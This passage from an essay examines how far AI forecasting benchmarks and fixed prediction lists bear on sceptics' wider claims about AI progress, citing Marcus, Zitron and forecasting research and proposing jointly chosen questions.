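ForecastBench is the forecasting test in Good Judgment's article. According to Epoch AI, it takes some questions from prediction markets, generates others automatically from databases, draws new sets regularly, and adjusts the scores for difficulty. This leaves less to the organiser's taste, though each question still has to come from a market or a database.

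### Do the results apply to sceptics' broader claims?

The fixed lists are good evidence against a common sceptical view that AI's abilities had stopped improving. AI beat the forecasts of several groups on several tests, so this evidence doesn't depend on someone picking out a foolish quotation. The lists are also evidence against confident denials of progress in mathematics. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw this progress, and notes that Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

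Many other sceptical claims match no question on these lists. Marcus (2026) argues in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that machines still make things up and still can't write a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. A score of 94% on FrontierMath doesn't show whether either claim is true. According to Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Zitron called Meta a dying company, which has to be checked against Meta's accounts rather than a benchmark.

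There is little good evidence that people who forecast benchmarks well are also right about larger matters. In the tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with how dangerous people thought AI and other threats would be by 2100. The survey about 2025 likewise found no clear difference in accuracy between people who expected human-level AI soon and people who expected it later. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments are poorly suited to such long-range subjects, because feedback is slow and short-term proxy questions are hard to find.

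One solution is to let people who disagree choose the questions together. In another Forecasting Research Institute project, 22 people did this for the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100, which one side put at 20% and the other at 0.12%. They looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. Sceptics and enthusiasts could do the same for AI's abilities, giving questions about reliability and everyday usefulness, which sceptics doubt, as much space as questions about test scores. They could draw on the ten challenges for AI that Marcus proposed to Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, at the end of 2024. These range from tasks ordinary people can do to tasks only exceptional people can do.

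Until such lists exist, a compiler can measure what share of sceptics' statements the current lists cover. Suppose that in a random sample of 100 sceptical statements, 15 match a question on a fixed list, and nine of those 15 failed. The failure rate among the matching statements is 60%, but the rate across all 100 could be anywhere from 9% to 94%, because the outcomes of the other 85 are unknown.
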